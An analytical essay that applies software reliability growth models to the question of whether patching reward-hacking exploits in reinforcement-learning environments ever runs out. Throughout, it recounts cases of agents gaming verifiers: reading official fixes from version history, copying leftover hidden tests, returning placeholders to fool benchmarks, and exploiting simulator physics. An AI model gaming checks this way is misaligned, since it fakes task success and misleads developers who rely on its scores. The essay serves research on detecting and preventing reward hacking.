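# Software reliability growth models and whether patching exploits in reinforcement-learning environments converges

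## The question and the argument behind it

Software reliability growth models are statistical models of how a program fails less often as its developers test it and fix the defects they find. Engineers have used them since the early 1970s, mainly to decide when a program is ready for release. Training AI systems now involves a similar cycle. Developers set a model tasks that software scores automatically, the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, the developers close the gap, and training resumes. It is unclear whether this cycle dies down, as the debugging of an ordinary program often appears to, or continues for as long as something keeps searching for gaps. The reliability models are useful because they specify the conditions under which it would die down.

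In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. The environment includes whatever the agent can act on, the task, and the rules for earning reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, describes a case from 2020. Researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The playground had no edge, and the hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it for ever, so they always won. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. For a while the agents played roughly as intended, with the hiders barricading themselves into rooms and the seekers using ramps to get over the walls. Then the seekers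 learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which the simulator permitted because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground. Meanwhile, the hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp through the outer wall and out of the game.

Much of the current concern is about environments in which agents write software. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how developers usually build one. They take a public code repository, restore it to its state just before a bug fix, and give the agent the bug report. The agent earns its reward if its code passes a set of hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. These tests and any scoring code around them make up the verifier, which determines how much reward the agent receives.

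The tests are a proxy for a correct repair, and a model can pass them without producing one. Reward hacking means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task. An exploit is a specific way of doing this in a given environment, such as deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or ending the program early with a success signal. A patch is a change that developers make to the verifier or the environment to try to block a known exploit. Patching matters because training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including exploits.

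One environment can contain several unrelated exploits. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model to write faster programs for graphics processors. Some of the model's programs moved their work to a parallel queue that the timer did not measure. Others returned a placeholder instead of computing anything, and others stored earlier results and returned those. Making the timer wait for every queue to finish fixes the untimed work but does not stop programs from returning placeholders.

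Models also exploit flaws in coding environments, as the box-surfing seekers did in theirs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines a task from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of coding tasks that developers use to measure models. In one recorded attempt, a model had opened the official fix in the repository's version history. Whether that attempt should count as cheating was contested, but the log contained the command. The researchers sealed the history and replayed the command, which no longer worked. Then they had models try the task afresh, and in one attempt in seven, a model read a copy of the hidden test left elsewhere in the system. After they removed the copy, a further round with two models produced one honest pass, and neither model accessed the protected material.

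That copy may have been the last exploitable route. But if the final round made four attempts with each of the two models, all eight attempts would still have missed a third route as easy to find as the leftover copy about 29 percent of the time.

### Faults, failures and the decision to release

Reliability engineers faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a coding agent. They distinguish between faults and failures. A fault, or bug, is a defect that can cause a program to behave wrongly, and a failure is an occasion when it does. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002), a failure occurs when certain inputs activate a fault and the program departs from its specification. A fault that no input reaches therefore causes no failures. The code is deterministic, so the randomness in failures comes from the inputs, since nobody knows where the faults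 are or when an input will next activate one.

Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of testing or use at a given moment. If a team sees 40 failures in its first 20 hours of testing and two in its last 20, the intensity has dropped from two an hour to one every ten hours. A graph of the cumulative failure count climbs steeply and then flattens. A reliability growth model is a formula for that curve, fitted to the failures already seen and used to predict later ones.

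The idea came from hardware. Engineers tested a prototype, redesigned the part that broke and tested again, and they noticed that reliability often improved along a regular curve. J. T. Duane published a well-known example in 1964. According to *Software Reliability* (Soyer, 2010), the first software model dates from 1967, but Jelinski and Moranda proposed the first widely used one in 1972. Software looked promising because it doesn't wear out with use as hardware does, so a program with no faults left would run correctly indefinitely.

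Managers wanted the models chiefly to help decide when to stop testing and release the software. Testing costs money and delays the product, but releasing too early leaves users to find the faults. An estimate of how many failures another month of testing would uncover helps with that decision, and Soyer treats the choice of a release date as one of the field's two central problems, along with the modelling itself. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), written for the American defence establishment, says the models are of "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. It adds that the same program can be reliable in one pattern of use and unreliable in another.

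In reinforcement learning, the program under test corresponds to the verifier and its environment. A failure is an attempt at reward hacking that the verifier wrongly rewards, a repair is a patch, and testing time is the number of attempts. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the verifier wrongly rewards, then plays much the same role as failure intensity. The analogy is loose in one important respect, because ordinary users encounter faults by accident and would rather avoid them, while an agent in training is rewarded for triggering them.

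Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) come closest to this question in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They treat retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair and ask whether failures then become rarer. One of their cases uses 479 reports from California of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Per mile driven, the rate fell for Cruise and Pony AI and showed no clear trend for Waymo or Zoox. Raw counts would have ranked the companies differently. Similarly, a fall in the number of exploits discovered is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into looking for them. Nobody seems to have fitted a reliability growth model to reward-hacking data, so there are no successful forecasts to support the comparison made here.

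### Four premises

Developers who patch an environment until it seems clean rely, usually without saying so, on an argument that needs four premises:

1. The exploits in the environment are finite and fixed in number.
2. Each patch removes one exploit and adds, on average, fewer than one.
3. The search that produced the past data resembles the search to come.
4. Developers can find the exploits that are left with affordable effort.

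A finite stock of exploits must run out if patches remove more than they add. Suppose an environment starts with 100 exploits and each patch removes one. If each patch also adds half an exploit on average, about 200 patches will clear the environment, but if each adds one, the stock will not shrink on average. Extrapolating the curve of discoveries requires future search to resemble past search. If the effort required is also manageable, a developer can plan for the end of the process rather than know only that it will come eventually.

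The premises closely follow the assumptions of the Jelinski–Moranda model. As Pai lists them, the program starts with a fixed number of faults, each repair is immediate and introduces no new ones, and every fault has the same constant chance of causing a failure. The patching argument doesn't require perfect repair, but the equal, constant chance matters more. If it holds, no faults are harder to find than others, and later searchers are no better at finding them than earlier ones. Without it, the patching argument needs separate support for the claims that future search will resemble past search and that the remaining exploits can be tolerated.

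All four premises are open to doubt. Whether the number of exploits is finite depends partly on what counts as one exploit. In the SWE-bench Pro task, the version history and the leftover copy could count as two exploits or as a single leak with two routes to it. An agent blocked on one route may also move to the nearest variant that still works, in which case a list of past exploits is little help in estimating how many there are. Repairs can have faults too, because a stricter test or a new access rule is itself code.

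Dharna and colleagues also recount a case from the computer game NetHack that shows the problem with assuming a constant search. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. One agent succeeded 40 percent of the time by staying on the top level and eating a yellow mould that made its character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters sometimes looked like the Oracle and the scoring code accepted them. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same environment without finding this exploit, so a discovery curve drawn from their results would not have indicated that it existed.

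Training makes far more attempts in an environment than testing does, so it can expose weaknesses that testing misses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports about 25,000 attempts in one training step. If a weakness is common to all the tasks and one attempt in 10,000 hits it, it would turn up two or three times in every step. A tester who makes a few dozen attempts would almost certainly miss it.

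### Four meanings of "converges"

The claim that patching converges can mean several things. The strictest version is that no exploits remain, so no agent could earn the reward without accomplishing the task. This is a property of the environment alone, regardless of which agent is searching it. A weaker version is that a particular search stops finding new exploits, so its cumulative count goes flat. Convergence can also mean that a given model's attack success rate reaches zero, or that it settles at a floor because developers know of an exploit but cannot block it without also rejecting honest solutions. Finally, it can mean that stronger models also fail to exploit the environment, including models that played no part in the patching.

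If no exploits remain, the other three follow. None of the three is enough to show that no exploits remain, and some can hold when others don't.

In *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers did not treat their coding environments as free of exploits even after they stopped finding new ones. Before training, they had a "hack agent" look for ways of obtaining the answers, and it found many that they had not seen before. They cleaned up the environments, ran the agent again, found more, and repeated this until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment. The process converged in the sense that discoveries stopped. The developers still audited the model's behaviour throughout training, reasoning that a changing model might discover shortcuts the hack agent had missed, and they set the reward to zero whenever they confirmed a hack. The share of attempts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2 percent,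 which is a good result for the combination of measures but does not show how many exploits were left.

The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models look for loopholes in simulated rules, and each round patches some of them. Most environments reached their highest scores early, but newly found loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 rounds, so anyone watching only the scores would have thought the process had settled.

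A model may also be trying just as hard when its success rate is low. Gui gave nine models tasks from large software projects in a sandbox with no network connection and no later versions of the code. Nearly all of them still searched for the answer, mostly on the harder problems, looking first in the version history, then in its raw storage, and then across the whole file system. The sandbox kept them from finding it, but the same searches might have succeeded if someone had left a copy of the fix on the disk, as in the SWE-bench Pro task.

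The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Luo and colleagues compared successive Anthropic models on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all the compared models had passed. Confirmed reward hacking affected 24 percent of the tasks for Opus 4.7 and 73 percent for the later Fable 5. On 25 tasks only Fable 5 had hacked the reward, and on one task only Opus 4.7 had. The figure fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1, on a somewhat smaller set of tasks. Access to the network and to version history differed between some groups of runs, so some of the change may come from the set-up rather than the models. Still, the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 should worry a developer about to begin a training run, because the run is meant to produce a stronger model than the one that helped with the patching, and that stronger model will be working in the environment before the run ends.

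## Models that assume a finite number of faults

The first premise of the patching argument is that an environment contains a fixed, finite number of exploits. The oldest widely used reliability models make the same assumption about faults in software. They describe how discovery would slow down if the assumption were true. They also provide a way to estimate the number of remaining faults from the timing of earlier discoveries, but the estimate is often too unstable to use.

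### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Suppose a program starts with N faults and every fault has the same rate φ of causing a failure. Over a very short time h, each remaining fault then has a chance of about φh of causing one. With k faults left, the chance that one of them does so is about kφh, which makes the failure intensity kφ. Developers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Just before the i-th failure they have repaired i − 1 faults and N − i + 1 remain, so the intensity is

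φ(N − i + 1).

The failure intensity stays constant between failures and drops by φ at each repair. The average wait for the next failure is 1 divided by the intensity, so it gets longer as fewer faults remain.

With N = 20 and φ = 0.01 per hour, the initial intensity is 0.2 failures per hour, and the first fault takes 5 hours to find on average. When one fault is left, the intensity is 0.01 failures per hour, so the last fault takes 100 hours on average. Finding all twenty takes about 360 hours on average, including about 228 for the last five. A team that stopped after 131 hours would typically have found three quarters of the faults in little more than a third of the time needed to find them all.

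These are averages, and the total time varies a good deal. The chance that a particular fault is still undiscovered after t hours is e^(−φt), so the expected number found by then is N(1 − e^(−φt)). Li (2023) shows in *A Study on Markov Process Modeling for Software Reliability Assessment* that the count has a binomial distribution, and notes that the count is certain to reach N eventually. In the example, the chance that 360 hours of testing finds all twenty faults is only about 57 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes about 600 hours.

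The number of faults has little effect on the total time. Starting with 40 faults instead of 20 adds about 68 hours to the average, because the first 20 turn up quickly when there are so many to find. Halving φ with 20 faults doubles the average to about 720 hours. If exploits behaved this way, how hard each one is to find would matter more to a developer than how many there are.

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, list assumptions that models of this kind share. Together with the fixed N, they would mean the following for an environment's exploits:

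- **A fixed number of faults.** Every exploit exists when the environment goes into use, and no patch, new tool or software update adds another.
- **Equal and constant rates.** In any hour, early or late in training, an agent is as likely to read an answer left in the version history as to fool a timer with a parallel queue.
- **Independent failures.** Finding one exploit doesn't help the agent to find another.
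- **Immediate and complete repair.** Developers patch each exploit before the next attempt. With thousands of attempts in one training step, an agent may use the same exploit many times before anyone notices. Counting only the first use of each exploit deals with the delay, but not with a patch that leaves a variant open.
- **Testing that resembles use.** The agent that searches for exploits beforehand searches in much the same way as the agent that later trains in the environment.

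The constant rate is probably the hardest of these assumptions to accept in reinforcement learning, because training is meant to change what the agent does. It is a more reasonable approximation in ordinary testing, at least while the same people run the same kinds of test.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

*Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) models the number of failures over time instead of the gaps between them. It treats failures as a Poisson process whose rate changes over time, so the count in any period follows a Poisson distribution and the counts in separate periods are independent.

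Let m(t) be the expected number of failures by time t, and let a be the value it approaches if testing never stops. Goel and Okumoto's model takes the intensity to be proportional to the expected number of faults still undiscovered:

m′(t) = b(a − m(t)), with m(0) = 0.

The remainder a − m(t) starts at a and shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so it equals a·e^(−bt). It follows that

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

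and the intensity, which is the slope of this curve, is ab·e^(−bt).

Engineers read *a* as the total number of faults because each fault causes one failure before its repair, so the number of failures in endless testing equals the number of faults found. Strictly, *a* counts only the faults that this kind of testing would find, which excludes any fault that no test input can reach. For an environment, *a* would be the number of exploits the searching agents could reach, so it could be larger for a more capable agent in the same environment.

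The parameter b in Goel–Okumoto plays the same role as φ in Jelinski–Moranda. With a = 20 and b = 0.01, the average curve is the same as in the Jelinski–Moranda example, and Pai calls the two models mathematically equivalent. But the total number of faults, N, is fixed in Jelinski–Moranda and random with mean a in Goel–Okumoto. Soyer reports that giving N a Poisson distribution turns Jelinski–Moranda into Goel–Okumoto.

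This affects what a developer should conclude from an unusually good or bad start. Both models give an average of 12.6 faults found in the first 100 hours. If testing has found 15, the Jelinski–Moranda intensity is down to 0.05 per hour, and if it has found only 10, the intensity is 0.10. The Goel–Okumoto intensity is 0.074 in either case. Finding 15 means that fewer of the original faults remain, but it also suggests that the program had more than 20 to begin with, and under the Poisson assumption the two effects cancel exactly. Which treatment is better for exploits depends on whether the developer has an independent reason to believe in a particular total, which is usually not the case.

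### Estimating the total number of faults

In practice nobody knows a or b in advance. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed failure times most probable. Suppose testing finds n faults in T hours. For the Goel–Okumoto model, the best value of a for a given b is

a = n / (1 − e^(−bT)).

The estimated total number of faults is the number found divided by the fraction that testing should have found so far. If the fraction is 80 percent and the team has found 40 faults, the estimated total is 50.

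The fraction depends on b, and the estimate of b depends on how early the discoveries came. Maximising the likelihood leads to the equation

1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1) = the average discovery time.

The left-hand side is always less than T/2 when b is positive, and it approaches T/2 as b approaches zero. If discovery slows over the test period, the average discovery time comes before the midpoint and the equation has a solution. If the average falls at the midpoint or later, no positive b solves the equation. The likelihood then keeps rising as b shrinks and a grows, so the estimated total number of faults is infinite.

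The estimate is very sensitive near that limit. Suppose a team finds ten faults in 100 hours. If the average discovery time is 30 hours, the estimated total is about 11. At 40 hours it is 14, at 45 it is 22, at 48 it is 47, and at 50 it is infinite. Chance alone typically moves the average of ten discovery times by about nine hours. A developer who has patched ten exploits and seen a mild slowdown in discoveries therefore couldn't tell from this estimate whether almost none or dozens remained.

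The Jelinski–Moranda model has the same weakness. Littlewood and Sofer's *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* explains it with a graph of intensity against failure number, which is a straight line that starts at Nφ and falls by φ with each failure, reaching zero when no faults are left. The data come from the left-hand part of the line, so estimating N requires extending the line to the horizontal axis. A small error in the slope can move the intersection a long way, and if the fitted line doesn't slope downward, it never reaches the axis.

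Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, show that the estimate of N is finite if and only if a least-squares line fitted to the gaps between successive failures, in order, slopes upwards. This means that the gaps must tend to lengthen. For tests that stop at a fixed time, Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, give a corresponding condition. If testing finds R faults in T hours, their discovery times must add up to less than T(R + 1)/2. With ten faults in 100 hours, the average discovery time must be below 55 hours.

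Data can fail these conditions even when every assumption of the model holds. In the example with 20 faults, the first gap averages 5 hours and the third about 5.6. With only three gaps, the fitted line slopes upwards exactly when the third gap is longer than the first. The third gap is shorter about 47 percent of the time, and the estimate is then infinite, although the true total is 20.

With real data, estimates of N can remain unreliable for longer. Most tests of these models have relied on a collection of failure times that John Musa of Bell Labs published around 1980. Littlewood and Sofer report that simple trend tests found reliability growth in only a few of the collection's seventeen data sets. In one data set, System 5, the estimate of N was still infinite after 150 failures. In System 3, the estimates after the tenth through fourteenth failures were 19, 55, infinity, 22 and 15.

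The estimates for System 3 then erred in the opposite direction. From the 25th failure onwards, the estimated total equalled the number of faults already found, which implied that none remained, but thirteen more failures followed. Littlewood and Sofer found that the model's reliability estimates were too optimistic in almost every data set they analysed, and they attribute this to the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. They also tried a Bayesian version, which starts from a spread of possible parameter values and gives a probability that no faults remain. After the 25th failure, that probability moved between 20 and 62 percent. This is more sensible than the original model's certainty, although they judged the Bayesian version's forecasts still somewhat optimistic.

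A range is more informative than a single estimate, but it can be enormous. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for sixteen of Musa's data sets, using a method that errs toward wide intervals. For one program with 136 known faults, the estimated total was 141 and the interval ran from 136 to 161. For another with 375 known faults, the estimate was 2,535, and the interval started at 814 and had no upper limit. Four of the sixteen intervals had no upper limit. The first program's developers could plan the rest of their testing with some confidence if they trusted the assumptions, but the second program's developers couldn't tell whether hundreds or tens of thousands of faults remained.

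Longer testing is of limited help. Finkelstein and colleagues prove that the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of N reaches the true value if testing continues without limit, but by then testing has found every fault and there is nothing left to forecast. For Goel–Okumoto, *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates need not converge to the true parameters even with unlimited testing. A program with finitely many faults can produce only finitely many failures, so after some point further testing yields no new failures from which to estimate the parameters.

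A better estimator may not solve the problem. *Estimating the number of faults in a software program*, a 1987 Bell Labs memorandum, compares maximum likelihood with two alternatives and concludes, without a proof, that the difficulty probably lies in the exponential model itself. That seems right when the rate of finding faults has slowed only a little, because a small population of hard-to-find faults and a large population of even harder-to-find faults produce nearly the same early record, and no estimator can reliably tell them apart from that record.

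### Searches that start slowly

In both models, discovery is fastest at the beginning. A real search may start slowly, because testers don't yet know the product or an agent hasn't yet learned where to look. S-shaped models allow for this with a cumulative curve that rises slowly, steepens, and then flattens towards a finite total. Ullah and colleagues give the usual explanation that testers become more skilled and then reach the faults that are harder to uncover.

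The delayed S-shaped model uses

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)).

This curve results if discovering each fault requires two random waits in a row, each with rate b. For example, an agent might first have to come across a leaked file and then learn that copying from it earns reward. With a = 20 and b = 0.01 per hour, the expected number of discoveries in the first ten hours is 0.09, compared with 1.9 under Goel–Okumoto. The intensity rises until hour 100, when the expected count is about five, and then falls.

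The inflection S-shaped model is more flexible:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt)).

When β is zero, this is the Goel–Okumoto curve. Larger values of β give slower starts, so with β = 4 the initial intensity is a fifth of its value at β = 0.

A developer who ignores a slow start can make two opposite mistakes. The first is to treat ten hours without a discovery as evidence that the environment is clean. Under the Goel–Okumoto model, this would have only about a 15 percent chance of happening if there were 20 exploits, but under the delayed S-shaped model it is expected. The second mistake comes later, while discoveries are speeding up, when the simpler models are likely to estimate an infinite total. An S-shaped model avoids both mistakes if the search really has a single learning phase. However, it adds another assumption that early data can't confirm, since a developer can't tell from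 a rising curve alone when discoveries will slow down.

### How well the models predict

The most encouraging results come from Tandem, which made computers designed to run without interruption. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, tried nine models on the company's test data. The Goel–Okumoto model gave the most stable estimates and the best predictions. Wood forecast 33, 33 and 10 remaining faults for three sets of software, and customers found 34, 28 and 9 in the first year.

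These forecasts are impressively close, but Wood had to change the data or the technique each time, including using a special two-stage model for the second forecast. He concluded that no single method could handle the differences between releases. The match is therefore weaker evidence than if one method, chosen beforehand, had produced all three forecasts.

Wood's results also depended on how the company measured testing. Only processor time gave credible results; calendar time and the number of tests did not. Some suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while a more sophisticated test could take 24 hours. Attempts by an AI agent vary in a similar way, from a quick edit to a long session with many commands, so a discovery curve for exploits may need computing time or the number of actions on its horizontal axis instead of the number of attempts.

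Ullah and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight models on 50 data sets. They collected 38 from published papers and added 12 from versions of two open-source projects. In all, 22 sets came from system testing, 10 from software in use, and 18 from open-source projects, whose records didn't separate testing from use. They fitted each model to the first two thirds of the data and used it to predict the rest, to imitate the position of a manager partway through a project.

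A model passed on a data set if it met two conditions. Its curve had to follow the first two thirds closely, with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its forecast of the final number of faults also had to be within 10 percent of the actual number. The passes were as follows:

| Model | System testing (22) | In use (10) | Open source (18) | All (50) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
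| Musa–Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Yamada exponential | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Generalized Goel | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

No model passed on even half of the fifty sets. The fitting procedure produced a Goel–Okumoto curve for 47 of them, but the model passed on only 15, so being able to fit a curve to past discoveries is weak evidence that it will forecast later ones. The paper's text credits the Gompertz and inflection models with good predictions on all the open-source sets, but its table records passes on only eight and seven of the 18, respectively.

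The 10 percent margin is also fairly generous for a developer deciding whether an environment is ready for training, because that decision depends on the faults that remain. Suppose a team has found 80 faults when it makes its forecast and eventually finds 100. A forecast of 92 would pass, even though it missed eight of the 20 faults still to come.

The rankings suggest that the right model depends on the kind of search. Ullah and colleagues think the S-shaped curves may have done well on open-source software because users were slow to respond to a new release, although they caution that those records differed from the industrial ones in other ways. On the 32 industrial sets, the Musa–Okumoto model did best with 17 passes, compared with 14 for the inflection model and nine for Goel–Okumoto. Musa–Okumoto's logarithmic curve has no finite total, so the expected count keeps rising even as discoveries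 become rarer.

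## Models in which discovery slows but faults remain

The Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models assume that every fault has the same discovery rate. Without that assumption, discoveries can almost stop while most of the faults are still in the program.

Suppose a program has 10 common faults, each causing failures at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and 100 rare ones, each with a rate of 0.0001 per hour. The initial failure intensity is 1.01 per hour, nearly all of it from the common faults. The probability that a fault with rate λ is still undiscovered after t hours is e^(−λt). After 100 hours, this is less than 1 in 20,000 for a common fault and 99 percent for a rare one. Testing has almost certainly found all 10 common faults and, on average, one rare one. The failure intensity has fallen 99 percent, to 0.0099 per hour, but about 99 of the 110 faults remain.

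If the ten common faults turned up after 10 hours on average and the rare one at hour 50, a fitted Goel–Okumoto model would estimate a total of 11.0 faults. That is the number already found, so the fit would miss all the remaining faults. Finding half of the rare faults would take about 6,900 hours, and finding all of them would take about 52,000 hours, or six years of continuous testing.

The program is much more reliable for anyone who uses it the way the testers did. But the patching argument concerns whether exploits run out, and removing only a tenth of an environment's exploits could cut its attack success rate by 99 percent.

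### Letting the rates differ

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, gives the general form of such models. They keep the assumptions of independent failures and immediate, perfect repair, but each fault i has its own constant rate λᵢ. The expected number found by time t is the sum, over all faults, of the chance of having found each:

m(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−λᵢt)).

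The intensity is then

m′(t) = Σλᵢe^(−λᵢt).

Jelinski–Moranda is the special case in which all the rates are equal. When the rates differ, the faults with the highest rates tend to be found first, so early repairs improve the program more than later ones. For a given total intensity, unequal rates always leave more faults undiscovered than equal rates. If the 110 faults in the example had shared the initial intensity equally, about 44 of them, instead of 99, would remain after 100 hours.

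Unequal rates can't explain discoveries that speed up, as in the S-shaped models. However the rates are spread, the intensity in this set-up only falls, and it falls more and more slowly. If discoveries speed up, some other assumption must have failed, probably the assumption that the rates are constant. The faults may also interact. Miller mentions experiments at NASA in which a program with two faults could fail more often than the two faults would cause it to separately.

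Bev Littlewood's 1981 model keeps the number of faults finite but draws each rate from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. With shape α and mean rate α/β, averaging over the rates gives

m(t) = N(1 − (β/(β + t))^α).

The number of faults found still approaches N, but the undiscovered fraction shrinks as a power of time instead of exponentially. With α = 0.5 and β = 10 hours, 30 percent of the faults remain after 100 hours, when the intensity has fallen by 97 percent, and 10 percent remain after 1,000 hours, when it has fallen by 99.9 percent. From there, each further tenfold cut in the remaining faults takes about a hundred times as much testing, because a fault that is still undiscovered after a long test is probably a rare one. The average rate of the remaining faults falls from 0.05 per hour at the start to about 0.005 after 100 hours.

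The Musa–Okumoto model has no N at all. Its expected count is

m(t) = (1/θ)ln(1 + λ₀θt),

where λ₀ is the initial intensity and θ controls how quickly it falls. The intensity is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt), which also equals λ₀e^(−θm(t)). Each expected discovery therefore lowers the intensity by the same proportion, whereas in Goel–Okumoto each lowers it by the same amount. With λ₀ = 1 per hour and θ = 0.1, the proportion is about 10 percent. The expected count is 24 after 100 hours, 46 after 1,000 and 69 after 10,000, so every tenfold increase in testing adds about 23 faults.

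Moranda had proposed a similar rule in 1975. As Li describes it, each repair multiplies the intensity by a constant, and the number of faults has no limit. Li sees no physical meaning in that model's parameters, but Miller gives a physical interpretation of the logarithmic curve. The curve arises, roughly, when the faults' rates form a geometric series, for example with each fault about 10 percent rarer than the one before. In experiments that measured each fault's rate by debugging the same program many times from the same starting point, the rates often followed a geometric pattern.

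The Duane power law, which came from hardware testing, is

m(t) = at^b, with b between 0 and 1.

The count rises in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With b = 0.5, quadrupling the testing time doubles the number of faults found and halves the intensity.

Miller shows that all these models belong to one family, in which the number of faults at rate λ is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ). When α is positive, the total is finite and the result is Littlewood's curve. Musa–Okumoto has α = 0, and the power law has α between −1 and 0, with β shrinking to zero. If α and β instead grow together without limit, all the rates become equal and the result is the exponential curve. The lower α is, the larger the share of very rare faults, and the slower the decline late in testing:

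| Model | Intensity late in testing | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | falls exponentially | finite |
| Littlewood | falls as 1/t^(1+α) | finite |
| Musa–Okumoto | falls as 1/t | unlimited |
| Duane | falls as 1/t^(1−b) | unlimited |

### What an unlimited count means

In the Musa–Okumoto model, the expected number of faults found is finite at any finite time, but it grows without bound if testing continues under the same conditions. Mathematically, a program can have infinitely many faults and a finite failure intensity if the faults' individual rates shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Miller says such an infinite list can be read as either a description of reality or a convenient approximation to a large finite number of faults.

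Malaiya (2020), in *Software Reliability Growth*, prefers the second reading and calls the term "infinite-faults-model" misleading. The logarithmic model applies as long as the expected count is below the number of faults present, which Malaiya considers practically always true. The Musa–Okumoto example supports this for ordinary testing. If the program had 110 faults, the expected count would not reach that total for about 600,000 hours, or 68 years.

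Reinforcement learning may reach the 600,000 hours much sooner. If each attempt counted as an hour of testing, 24 training steps at Xiaomi's 25,000 attempts per step would be enough. The difference between a large finite stock of exploits and an unlimited one could therefore matter in a training run, even though it hardly matters to a software tester.

### Why the record seldom settles the question

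A model's good fit is not evidence about whether the number of faults is finite. For example, the Musa–Okumoto curve above and a Littlewood curve with 112 faults, α = 0.1 and β = 10 hours give expected counts that never differ by more than 0.7 over the first 100 hours. Chance alone would typically move the final count of 24 by four or five, so no test could reliably separate the two curves. Between hours 100 and 1,000, the Musa–Okumoto curve predicts 22 further discoveries and the Littlewood curve predicts 18. Between hours 10,000 and 100,000, they predict 23 and 12 respectively. Miller concludes that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models when the record covers a limited period.

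Forecasts can also diverge much sooner. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, generated failures at a constant average rate of one every two units of time, so the imaginary program was not improving. A logarithmic curve fit the first 100 units about as well as the true straight line. For the next 100 units, the straight line predicts 50 failures and the logarithmic curve about 27. Neither has a finite total, but a developer who chose the logarithmic curve would wrongly expect the program to improve.

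The failure record is more helpful when discoveries have slowed sharply. Miller's *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* reproduces simulations done with Ariela Sofer, in which each process produced an average of 40 failures in 100 units of time and the models had to forecast failures over the next 25. When the failures came from a logarithmic process, 1.6 more were due on average, but the exponential curve forecast 0.2. When they came from an exponential process, 0.5 more were due, but the logarithmic curve forecast 3.0. Picking whichever of three curves fitted best gave much closer average forecasts of 1.7 and 0.8, respectively. However, the true curve was always among the three or a limiting case of them, and a developer with a real program has no such guarantee.

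In a study in the same document, Peter Keiller and Miller tried six curves, and several rules for choosing between them, on 20 real data sets. They could not strongly recommend any of them. On one data set, with 40 percent of the testing done, the logarithmic curve forecast about 20 more failures, but only three followed. On another, at the halfway point, it forecast about 45 more, and 81 followed. Malaiya describes a comparison in which the logarithmic model was the most accurate of five, but it still tended to underestimate how many faults would eventually turn up, even though it has no upper limit.

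### How much fault rates vary in practice

If we can't tell from past discoveries which curve is right, it helps to know how many rare faults real programs contain. The best-known evidence is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them problems, since installing a fix takes effort and can introduce new errors. The answer depended on how often each fault would cause problems if left unfixed, so he estimated the distribution of these rates from IBM's service records. Most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of faults that caused frequent problems, and these tended to be found early.

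According to Miller, Adams reported that the number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate, a pattern that a colleague, R. W. Phillips, noticed first. Rare faults therefore greatly outnumbered common ones. If the pattern held for rates all the way down to zero, the discovery curve would follow a power law and the total number of faults would not be finite.

A later analysis casts doubt on that extrapolation. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report that Mullen fitted Adams's data better with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve. This model has a finite number of faults, and the number falls off at the very lowest failure rates. But service records include only faults that have caused a problem, so they contain little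 information about the rarest ones.

In the log-normal fits for five IBM products, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of a fault's failure rate was between 2.56 and 3.51. At the median, 3.44, the rates in the central 95 percent of the distribution span a factor of about 700,000. The rarer half of the faults would account for about 0.03 percent of failures before any repairs, or about 0.5 percent at 2.56, so a team could eliminate nearly all the failures without fixing any of those faults.

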